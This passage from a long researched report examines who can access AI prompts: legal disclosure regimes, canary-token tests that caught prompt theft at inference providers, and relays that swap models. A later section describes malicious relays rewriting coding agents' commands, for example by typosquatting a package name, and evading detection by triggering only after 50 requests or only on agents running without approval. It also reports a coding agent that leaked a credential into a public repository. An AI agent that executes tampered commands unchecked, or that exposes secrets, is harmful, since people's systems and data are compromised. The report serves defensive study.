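After the preservation order, the court also required OpenAI to disclose chat logs. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported that on January 5, 2026, Judge Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. The magistrate judge had relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI told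 users that the sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business and API customers. The publishers therefore got chats from before the preservation order, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The data OpenAI set aside in 2025 presumably still exists.

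A company that uses an AI provider can therefore lose control of its text because of a court case between other parties. It can at least follow the case through public court records, which it cannot do with an intelligence directive.

### Britain's secret notices

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to be able to give the authorities access when they ask for it. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the authorities need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

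Such a notice comes closer to a government-ordered back door than anything in the American statutes above, because the company must change its system and keep quiet about it. The public knows about one example mainly through leaks. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but press reports in October described a second notice limited to British users' data.

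The Act covers overseas companies that serve people in the United Kingdom, and its definition of a telecommunications service is probably broad enough to include AI providers. Nobody outside government can say whether any of them has received a notice. Apple's customers could see a feature disappear, but a hosted model usually has no such feature to remove because the provider already reads prompts in plain text.

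### What Chinese law requires

People who worry about Chinese AI services usually cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call for that help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 8 requires the agencies to follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

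Two other laws look more like ordinary powers to obtain data. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state-security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies must go through "strict" approval procedures, but the article does not mention a court. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law, in the original 2017 text, requires network operators to give the same agencies "technical support and assistance", which it does not define. The law also requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

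Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's approval. A Chinese provider sued in New York could therefore face conflicting legal obligations, much like an American provider caught between a warrant and European privacy law.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gave American regulators an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not oblige Huawei to plant back doors and that the intelligence law did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered little because companies could enforce few limits on the Chinese state. Jeremy Daum of Yale has argued that foreign commentators overread Article 7, which states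 a general duty to help with lawful work but sets out no procedure for seizing data.

Cory (2026) testified to a US congressional commission in April 2026 that companies in China have a standing duty to cooperate with the state, that no independent court can review the state's access to data, and that nothing requires the state to disclose when it accesses data. Lin (2026), another witness, argued that Chinese law makes it easier for the military to use commercial data.

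Daum's reading of the text seems fair, but Clarke's argument matters more to a buyer. A company with staff and servers in China can hardly refuse the security services by disputing the meaning of "in accordance with law". Chinese authorities have used their power over companies, including American ones. In 2004 Yahoo's operation in China gave the police account information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison.

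No comparable public case involves prompts sent to a Chinese AI model. This is weak reassurance, since Chinese law does not require anyone to publish such a case. The United States also keeps much secret, but it publishes counts of surveillance targets, and providers fight some demands in open court.

### What regulators found about DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission came closest to documenting where a Chinese provider sent people's prompts. It examined DeepSeek's chatbot service between January 15 and February 15, 2025, and DeepSeek then suspended new downloads. The company had sent personal data to three firms in China and one in the United States without asking users or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

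One of the Chinese recipients was Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had sent it the text of users' prompts as well as device and network information. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience. The commission considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary and confirmed that DeepSeek had blocked it from April 10. It also recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted.

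The commission estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users, but this may count the same person many times. The service had about 50,000 daily users for a month, which adds up to 1.5 million. The finding about prompts does not depend on this estimate.

An official at the commission noted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission, Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported. DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a Korean privacy policy and resumed downloads on April 28, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

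The Korean finding is good evidence that DeepSeek disclosed prompts to another company without telling users, but not that the Chinese government read them. It also concerned the consumer service, so it does not establish what happened to business customers' API traffic.

European regulators acted against DeepSeek mostly because it could not satisfy them about how it handled user data. Fortune (2025) reported that Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation and blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. The authority had found the company's answers about its data practices completely insufficient, and DeepSeek had maintained that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She objected that DeepSeek sent German users' data to China without demonstrating that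 the data would have protection there equivalent to the European standard. European law requires the company to demonstrate this, so Kamp did not need to prove that any Chinese official had looked at the data.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in an April 2025 report, asserting that Chinese laws compel companies to share data with the state. It also alleged that DeepSeek sent American users' data to the Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier. Such a connection would give the state an opportunity to collect prompts, but it does not show that the state did so.

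### The House report of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Select Committee on the CCP and the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation focused on where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

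Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) recounts that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an outside developer noticed.

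*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report as a warning against using these models. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings, on how widely companies use the models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers copied American models, China's strategy of building dependence, and growing security risks. The list does not include a finding that a Chinese developer gave an American customer's prompts to the Chinese government, though the report's classified annex may contain more.

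The committees accepted that a company is much less likely to send user data directly to China if it runs the model on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). However Article 7 is interpreted, a developer cannot hand over prompts it never receives. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

The public report adds very little to what the statutes already showed about compelled disclosure. According to the foreword, Chinese developers "answer to Beijing" and a company that adopts their models takes on their influence. That may be a reason to worry about how a model behaves, which is a separate concern from disclosure. The foreword's most dramatic example, a series of breaches at South Korean banks, involves an attacker who chose a DeepSeek model as a tool and misused it.

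### European limits on foreign orders

European law is meant to stop companies from automatically obeying foreign orders for personal data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court judgment or official decision demanding personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance between police forces. The article still allows a transfer that has another legal basis under the GDPR. European data protection authorities consider a CLOUD Act warrant alone generally not enough to justify a transfer. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

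The GDPR protects only personal data, so it doesn't cover an engineering drawing that identifies no one. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, fills part of that gap. Article 32 requires cloud and similar providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or member state law. If no treaty covers the demand, the provider may comply only if, among other conditions, the foreign legal system requires such demands to be reasoned and proportionate and allows a court there to review the provider's objection. The provider must disclose only the minimum, and must tell the customer first unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

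Neither law cancels an American warrant. Both give the provider grounds to object and can penalize it for complying too readily, but the American court can also penalize it for refusing. The provider has to choose whether to comply, and the customer may never learn that it made that choice.

The Data Act requires providers to publish on their websites which jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under and to describe their measures against foreign government access. Buyers can check this information before signing, and a vague description is a reason to ask more questions.

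### A German firm and a Frankfurt data centre

Suppose a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart uses a model run by an American provider. It has chosen the provider's Frankfurt region, so the provider stores the prompts and runs the model there. The firm has no zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement, and the provider keeps its prompts for 30 days. The prompts contain customers' names, prices and design details.

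Suppose American prosecutors are investigating one of the firm's customers for evading sanctions and want the prompts that mention that customer. They get a warrant and serve it on the provider's headquarters in California. The CLOUD Act covers the logs if engineers or systems under the parent company's control can retrieve them. The provider can object that disclosure would violate Article 48 and the Data Act, and the judge will weigh the objection. If the provider loses or decides not to fight, it sends the logs, and a secrecy order may bar it from telling the firm.

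Hosting in Frankfurt would not change the firm's status under Section 702 either. Its employees are non-Americans outside the United States, so US agencies could target them if the agencies expected to obtain foreign intelligence. A 2022 executive order forbids collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but a president can withdraw it.

| Demand | Does storage in Frankfurt prevent it? | Would the firm know? |
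|---|---|---|
| American search warrant served on the provider | No, if the American parent controls the data | Not if a judge orders secrecy |
| Directive under Section 702 | No, while existing directives remain in force | No |
| Preservation order in an American lawsuit | No | Possibly, from the public court file |
| British technical capability notice | No, if the provider serves British users | No |
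| German criminal investigation | No, it makes German access easier | Usually, but perhaps only afterwards |
| Chinese demand for data | Largely, if neither the provider nor its suppliers operate in China | Not applicable in that case |

Lawyers at the University of Cologne similarly concluded that control over data matters more than its location when American authorities order disclosure. Their opinion, written for Germany's Interior Ministry, became public in December 2025. Microsoft's French legal director, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, but added that this had never happened. Buyers need to know both whether a provider can be legally compelled to disclose data and whether it has done so.

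Data residency reduces routine cross-border transfers, which simplifies GDPR compliance, and it can satisfy customers or regulators who insist on European storage. It also strengthens the provider's argument in an American court that European law is relevant. But it makes the data easy for German authorities to obtain. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let authorities in one member state send orders directly to many online service providers in another. The providers generally have ten days to answer.

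Limiting what the provider keeps can reduce the firm's exposure more than changing where the data is stored. With ZDR, the prosecutors' warrant for past prompts would turn up account records and perhaps flagged content, but no ordinary conversations. Encryption keys that only the firm holds would protect stored copies, though the provider would still need readable text to run an ordinary model.

The firm should also ask which company in the provider's group controls the Frankfurt logs, whether staff outside Europe can open them, and whether the provider promises to challenge foreign orders and to notify customers when it legally can. No test from outside will reveal a secret order. To avoid American orders to its provider, the firm would need a provider that no American company controls and that does little business in the United States, or it could run a model on its own machines. A German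 court could still order the firm to hand over the text, but the firm would know about the order and could contest it itself.

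## What have planted secrets shown about who reads prompts?

A customer cannot look inside a provider's servers, but it can put canary tokens in its prompts. These are unique fake secrets or links that alert their owner when someone uses them. Between July and November 2026, Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens to widely used AI services, and several people and companies used the tokens.

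### How a canary test works

Suppose a company wants to know whether anyone reads the supplier contracts that its employees paste into an AI assistant. It writes a fake contract and adds a link to a page on a web server it controls. The link appears nowhere else and contains a long random string, so nobody could guess it. The company sends the contract in a single request and records the time, account, aggregator, inference provider, model and privacy settings. It makes a new link for each further request.

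The company's server then logs every visit to the link, with the time, the visitor's internet address and the software the visitor claims to be using. Since the link existed in only one prompt, a visit means some person or program took it from that prompt or from a copy. If the company had sent the same link to two providers, it could not tell which one had leaked it.

Planted credentials catch a different sort of reader. They are often a key to an empty AWS account. The key works, so AWS responds to a thief who tries it and records everything the thief attempts. Automatic systems open links for many reasons, but very few have an innocent reason to log in with somebody else's key.

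To rule out some false alarms, the company should switch off the model's web tools, because a model that can browse may open the link while answering. It should also keep its own security software away from the link, since its gateway may store the prompt and another program may then scan the stored copy. It should also create some links that it never sends to a provider. If those get visits too, the leak is probably in its own records.

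A hit shows which route the prompt took, but any firm on that route could have read the text. To narrow down which one did, the company can send new canaries to the same provider through a different aggregator, or to a different model at the same provider, and see whether the visits continue.

### What silence proves

Let *p* be the share of requests on a route that someone reads and acts on in a way the canary records. A single canary stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If the requests are independent of each other, *n* canaries all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

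1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If someone acts on 1 per cent of requests, 100 canaries have a 63 per cent chance of detecting it, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. If someone acts on only 0.1 per cent, 300 canaries have a 26 per cent chance, and the company needs about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

The formula also gives an upper limit on *p* when there are no hits. The limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of no hits is only 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. With no hits from 300 canaries, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 1 per cent. For small tests the approximation is slightly too high. With no hits from ten canaries, it gives a limit of 30 per cent, while the exact formula gives 26.

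*p* is the share of requests in which someone uses the bait, which can be much smaller than the share someone stores or reads. Suppose a provider copies a share *s* of requests, and whoever sees the copies uses the bait in a share *a* of them. Then *p* = *s* × *a*. If *a* is 5 per cent, the provider could be copying 20 per cent of all requests even though none of 300 canaries was triggered. If *a* is zero, it could copy everything, so no number of untriggered canaries can show that a provider stored nothing. The log would stay empty if an employee read contracts only for the prices, a provider trained a model on the text, or an intelligence agency avoided touching suspicious links.

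The assumption of independence can also fail, because thieves often work in bursts. Suppose an intruder copies all of a provider's traffic for one hour a week. The company has an 83 per cent chance of catching the intruder if it sends 300 canaries at random times over several months, but only about a 1 per cent chance if it sends them all in one randomly chosen hour. The company also has to keep watching for visits long after it stops sending canaries. Dragos recorded a visit to one link 24 days after the prompt, and visits to another more than two months after.

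### How Dragos ran its test

HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results on November 19. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the bait included AWS keys, remote-login passwords, unique links and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so Dragos could match any use of it to the model, router and privacy setting involved.

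Dragos also tried to map the firms that handled each request, using what Moore called "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a tool that lists the machines between two points on the internet. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes two methods. Each request contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly broken requests to trigger errors. When a router receives an error from the next firm in the chain, it wraps that error in one of its own, and the layers show which firms the request passed through.

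Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. Many of these systems may be harmless network equipment, but a customer cannot check the contract of a firm it does not know about.

Dragos has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells threat detection, software supply-chain security and incident response. The full title of Moore's article even includes the claim that the reader's AI supply chain "needs canaries". Dragos also withheld the names of the providers, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests on them. That is a good reason to be careful with its interpretations. The hits are better supported, because some of the companies involved have since confirmed parts of the story against their own interests.

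### Three breached providers

Attackers stole data from inside three inference providers, starting in mid-July or earlier, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos sent them to one provider during a few short windows in late October, one key per request, and the attacker got every request sent in those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Someone who had broken into the software that runs the model would have missed the rejected requests, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the provider.

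That is probably right, but KBY Technologies notes that it is Dragos's interpretation of the pattern, not a confirmed cause. An attacker who could read a log of incoming requests would have obtained the same keys. If the attacker did copy requests on arrival, a ZDR setting could not have prevented the theft, which would have happened before the setting took effect. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR.

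The thief tried some of the keys within hours, then listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to create new user accounts to keep access. In total, the thief sent tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The AWS accounts were empty, so the thief gained nothing from them, but real customers' prompts were going through the same systems. Dragos thinks the thief almost certainly copied those prompts too, and it is hard to see why a thief would have taken only the fakes.

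One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, since someone on a single rented server used secrets from both. On November 1 this attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer defences, but only to check whether keys they already had still worked.

The late-October breach also shows how easily a small test can miss a theft. A couple of hundred keys is about one for every 10,000 prompts that Dragos sent. A company that scattered 300 canaries at random over the same services and months would have had about a 3 per cent chance of noticing, although a single canary sent to the right provider in one of those windows would have revealed the theft.

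Together AI, an American inference provider, says one of its AI coding agents put a credential in a public code repository that opened a private store of prompt samples. An outsider downloaded the samples and tried using secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. The samples dated mainly from four days between June 24 and July 14 and included five decoy credentials from security researchers, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026).

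The dates and decoys suggest that this was the earliest of Dragos's three breaches, though Dragos has not confirmed it. Customers were exposed because Together AI had collected copies of their prompts for software testing, which it says it was authorized to do, so the thief did not need to intercept anything.

### Marketplace sellers who kept the prompts

Other readers got prompts without breaking in, by selling inference on a marketplace. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer to run a model there, and the marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers who undercut their competitors and logged the requests they received.

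The people who tried the planted secrets looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. Several of the planted AWS keys were also tested from the same computer. A program could trigger most alerts from planted secrets, but someone who types in a password has very likely read the prompt.

Dragos had sent one of those keys only through a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, The Hacker News reported. So a customer could have deliberately avoided the marketplace and still had its prompts reach a stranger in France. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped the forwarding.

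*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that Dragos did not name the marketplace or connect it with OpenRouter. The behaviour was not new, since Liu and colleagues had already caught intermediaries touching planted credentials. A German blog post on the Dragos study, *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), says that hardly any of it took a sophisticated attack and that often no attack was needed. This seems fair for the marketplace, where sellers receive readable prompts as a normal part of the job and the only safeguard is their honesty.

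### Links opened days after the request

The most widespread problem involved one Chinese AI lab. From July to October, someone or something fetched the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the figure was about two-thirds, so the privacy settings gave no visible protection. At the overall rate, five canaries would have detected the problem about 97 per cent of the time.

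Dragos did not name the lab in its report. Reuters identified it as MiniMax on November 26, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026).

Many MiniMax users already knew by then, because on November 21 OpenRouter had begun emailing paying customers to warn them that third parties might have read their MiniMax prompts and the answers. According to 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, a Korean news report, each email listed the number of requests the customer's account had sent to MiniMax models, the period they covered, and the companies that had carried them. Somebody had opened a researcher's test links between 40 and 130 hours after the requests finished. OpenRouter did not name the researcher, but the method and dates match the Dragos study.

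The email also contained the comparisons that point to MiniMax. Identical tests of other developers' models at the same hosting companies drew no visits, with one exception. If the hosts had been opening the links, those tests should have drawn visits too. For MiniMax models, the visits followed the same pattern whether MiniMax received the request directly or through a host.

Three hosts, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, told OpenRouter that they had passed MiniMax requests on to MiniMax. The Hacker News also reports that prompts sent to American companies reselling MiniMax's models triggered the same visits. Hosts therefore did not always run these models themselves. A customer who had picked an American host to keep its text away from China could easily have missed this, because nothing in an ordinary answer would have revealed it.

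Like MiniMax's systems, those of one large American provider returned to a secret link. They kept fetching it for more than two months after Dragos included it in a single request to the provider's search service.

### How the companies responded

On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. Some of those endpoints lost their status only as a precaution, so the total doesn't show how many ZDR promises were broken. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found to be breached. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

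In perhaps the most useful change, OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run its own continuous checks and is examining network paths to find providers that forward requests to others. Endpoints that lost ZDR status will have to pass validation to regain it. Regular tests would be clearly better than trusting providers' stated policies, though they will catch only readers who use the planted secrets.

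Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Atlas Cloud also told customers who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat every secret in those requests as exposed. It told them to search their prompts and answers for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke any they found.

MiniMax published its own notice on November 24. It said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax acknowledged that some of these requests were ones OpenRouter listed as ZDR. It said it had since turned the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It also said that the system had recorded only links and internet addresses, and that the company had found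 no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties.

If MiniMax is right, a password in the body of a prompt was never in its logs, and Atlas Cloud's advice goes further than necessary. But a customer cannot verify MiniMax's account, and replacing a password is much less trouble than losing control of the system it opens, so Atlas Cloud's advice is the sensible one to follow.

### Does a security monitor explain the visits?

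MiniMax's explanation is plausible, because security products often open links automatically to check for malicious pages. But a monitor that protects users from dangerous links would normally check them at once, and these visits came two to five days later. The news site Startup Fortune, which 송 cites, argued that the visits looked more like someone returning to stored text than like a live filter.

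The delay is weaker evidence than that suggests, because a program can save links and work through them days later, which is roughly what MiniMax now describes. The delay does show that MiniMax's systems kept at least the links for days after the requests had finished. These included links from requests that customers had marked ZDR, so whatever the monitor was for, those requests did not get zero retention in any ordinary sense.

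Two other observations support MiniMax's account. First, nobody used the AWS keys in the prompts sent to its models, although the thieves at the breached providers had tried the keys they found within hours. A program that collects only links would ignore a key. Second, the visits stopped on October 22. According to OpenRouter's email, MiniMax had told StreamLake that it ran content moderation on its endpoints until that date and then switched on ZDR. The matching dates are good evidence that MiniMax controlled whatever was opening the links.

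However, MiniMax's two explanations do not fully match. Content moderation means examining a prompt's text, but the later notice described a security system that recorded only links and addresses. Both explanations may loosely describe one system, or there may be two systems and the notice covers only one.

| What Dragos or OpenRouter reported | Does it fit an automatic link monitor? |
|---|---|
| Visits 40 to 130 hours after the request | Yes, if the monitor worked from a stored list |
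| No use of the planted AWS keys | Yes |
| Visits stopped on October 22 | Yes |
| Attempts to copy private code repositories named in the prompts | Only partly |
| A link opened from a workplace chat after 24 days | No, but an investigation of the monitor might explain it |

The attempts to copy code came after October 22. A program on a different company's cloud tried to download private repositories that Dragos had mentioned in prompts, but only those mentioned to MiniMax's models. References to repositories are often links, so the program may have been working from MiniMax's list. However, a security scanner has little reason to download a whole repository, while someone gathering code to train a model has a strong reason to. Somebody either still had the contents of prompts from before October 22 after the monitor stopped, or was still collecting newer ones. The News International reported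 that MiniMax has not commented on these attempts.

### The link in the workplace chat

Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of its prompts, someone posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app made by ByteDance. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it.

Whether MiniMax's monitor can explain this depends on whose model the prompt used, and the published accounts are less clear on that than they first appear. The Hacker News and KBY Technologies describe the chat in their passages about the unnamed Chinese lab, but neither states that the prompt went to that lab's model. The News International, relaying Reuters, includes the chat in an account of MiniMax and adds that MiniMax did not comment on it. The Sentinel's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* comes closest to a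 direct statement, reporting that someone accessed information weeks after it was sent through MiniMax-powered services. webindia123's *Chinese AI models raise data security concerns after US probe* (2026) has almost the same sentence and credits it to The Epoch Times, so the two count as one source.

The prompt was therefore very probably sent to a MiniMax model, but the evidence is how journalists arranged their accounts and one second-hand sentence. Even if this is correct, the chat may not have been MiniMax's, because a host that forwarded the request could have kept a copy. The use of Feishu does not implicate ByteDance, which makes the app, because many Chinese companies use it.

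Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. Whoever posted the whole link must have found the rest somewhere, and Dragos inferred that they were reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But MiniMax said it kept links in its security logs, so an engineer could have searched those logs for the eight characters, found the complete link and pasted it into a chat to ask colleagues what it was. Several people opening it within two minutes would fit such an investigation. Some chat programs also fetch links automatically to show a preview, so six devices may not mean that six people clicked.

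On that reading, nobody was spying on customers, and the episode is mainly embarrassing. That is still a guess, which MiniMax could easily confirm or deny. Either way, the link stayed in someone's records for 24 days, and staff could find it and pass it around. A person retrieved the link, even if an automatic monitor first recorded it.

### Theft, broken promises and link scanning

A customer would need to respond differently to these cases, although news reports tended to describe them all as leaked prompts. At the three providers, intruders stole the prompts, which could have happened even if a provider had excellent policies and followed all of them. The right response to a hit from this kind of theft is to change any real passwords in the affected traffic and tell the provider, which may well not know about it.

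A marketplace seller who runs a model necessarily receives the prompt, and the marketplace's terms may even permit the seller to log it. But no privacy policy would justify trying the passwords in the prompt.

The complaint against MiniMax is that it broke the ZDR promise. MiniMax could answer that ZDR has exceptions for safety, and 송 notes that OpenRouter's documentation does contain one for essential safety checks. But providers generally justify such exceptions by pointing to suspicious content, and MiniMax's system visited links from most of the prompts in the test. An exception that broad would leave very little of the promise. MiniMax's monitor is also fairly close to a back door, because somebody built it deliberately, it took data out of prompts, and customers did not know about it. If its purpose was what MiniMax describes, it was an undisclosed security feature, but canary hits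 cannot show its purpose.

The American provider that kept returning to a link looks like the mildest case. A search service has to visit web pages, and it may save new addresses to check again later. Unless the provider had promised to discard the link, revisiting it may not have broken any rule.

Even harmless scanning can expose confidential material. Many companies share documents through private links that work for anyone who has the address. A scanner that opens one also receives the document, which may be far more sensitive than the prompt that contained the link.

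## Can a customer tell whether an endpoint serves the promised model unaltered?

A canary token can reveal that someone used a secret from a prompt, but not which model answered. A seller can sell access to an expensive model and send the requests to a cheaper one, or change the answers before returning them. To detect either, a customer has to compare the endpoint's answers with those of the real model.

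Model substitution affects privacy as well as quality. A company that picks a model usually checks the terms of the firm that runs it. If a relay sends the request to a different model, the prompt may go to a host whose terms nobody at the company has read. Anyone who can swap the model or edit the answer can also read the prompt, so evidence of tampering usually means that a party the customer never agreed to has access to its prompts.

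### The market for resold access

Much of the relays' business comes from people who cannot easily buy from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not support customers in mainland China, and official prices are steep for students. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the German security research centre CISPA, found 17 relays in the code behind 187 academic papers. Peer-reviewed journals and conferences had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the relays, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

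Starting a relay takes little skill. Eleven of the 17 ran on free software, mainly One API and its offshoot New API, which pools access keys and lets the operator resell them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports about 1.25 million downloads of New API. Relays also buy from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about the study by Liu and colleagues, repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a seller on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. That seller gets its keys from a larger reseller, which goes through OpenRouter to the host. The seller, the reseller, OpenRouter and the host can all read the prompt, but the developer knows only about the seller.

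A relay's log is worth money because it may contain source code, passwords and business documents, and because each entry pairs a real question with a strong model's answer. Developers can train their own models on such pairs, a technique called distillation.

*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports a June 8 warning from China's Ministry of State Security. The ministry said some relays kept user data on their servers without adequate encryption, so it could leak or be sold. It was also concerned about Chinese data leaving the country without authorisation, the reverse of the usual Western worry.

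In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, of extracting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The developers sent some of their requests through relays, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions and make the requests harder to trace.

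This evidence for a trade in stored prompts is circumstantial. Such a trade would make commercial sense, because demand for questions paired with good answers is clearly strong and a relay operator already has a supply of them from paying customers. But the ministry described only a risk, and the American agencies described developers buying access, not other customers' logs.

### Relays that rewrote commands

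The evidence of tampering is more direct. Liu and colleagues found that one of 28 paid relays and eight of 400 free ones inserted malicious code. They bought access to the paid relays from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify stores, and collected the free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, executed every command it returned, and watched for unexpected network traffic and file changes.

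Such an edit can be as small as two swapped letters. In one of the researchers' examples, the model returns a command for the agent to install "requests", a popular Python package, and the relay changes the name to "reqeusts", which an attacker has registered. The altered command is still valid, and the agent has no original to compare it with.

All 17 relays that used the planted AWS credentials were free, as was the one that emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. None of the 28 paid relays did either, but that sample is too small to show that paid relays are safer. The true rate among them could still be as high as 10 per cent, well above the 4 per cent found among the free ones.

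Two of the malicious relays hid what they were doing. One began its attack only after 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that were working on Rust or Go programming projects and running commands without asking for approval. A customer who tested either relay with a few dozen ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

An operator can also expose its customers unintentionally. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy relays, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking the user. The users had no practical way to know that their code was passing through a research team's servers.

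By contrast, Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers from the 20 relays they tested. The two results are compatible because they sent harmless, self-contained requests with no credentials and did not run any of the commands. They also chose relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal. Four of the relays still returned tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden.

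### Identifying a model by its answers

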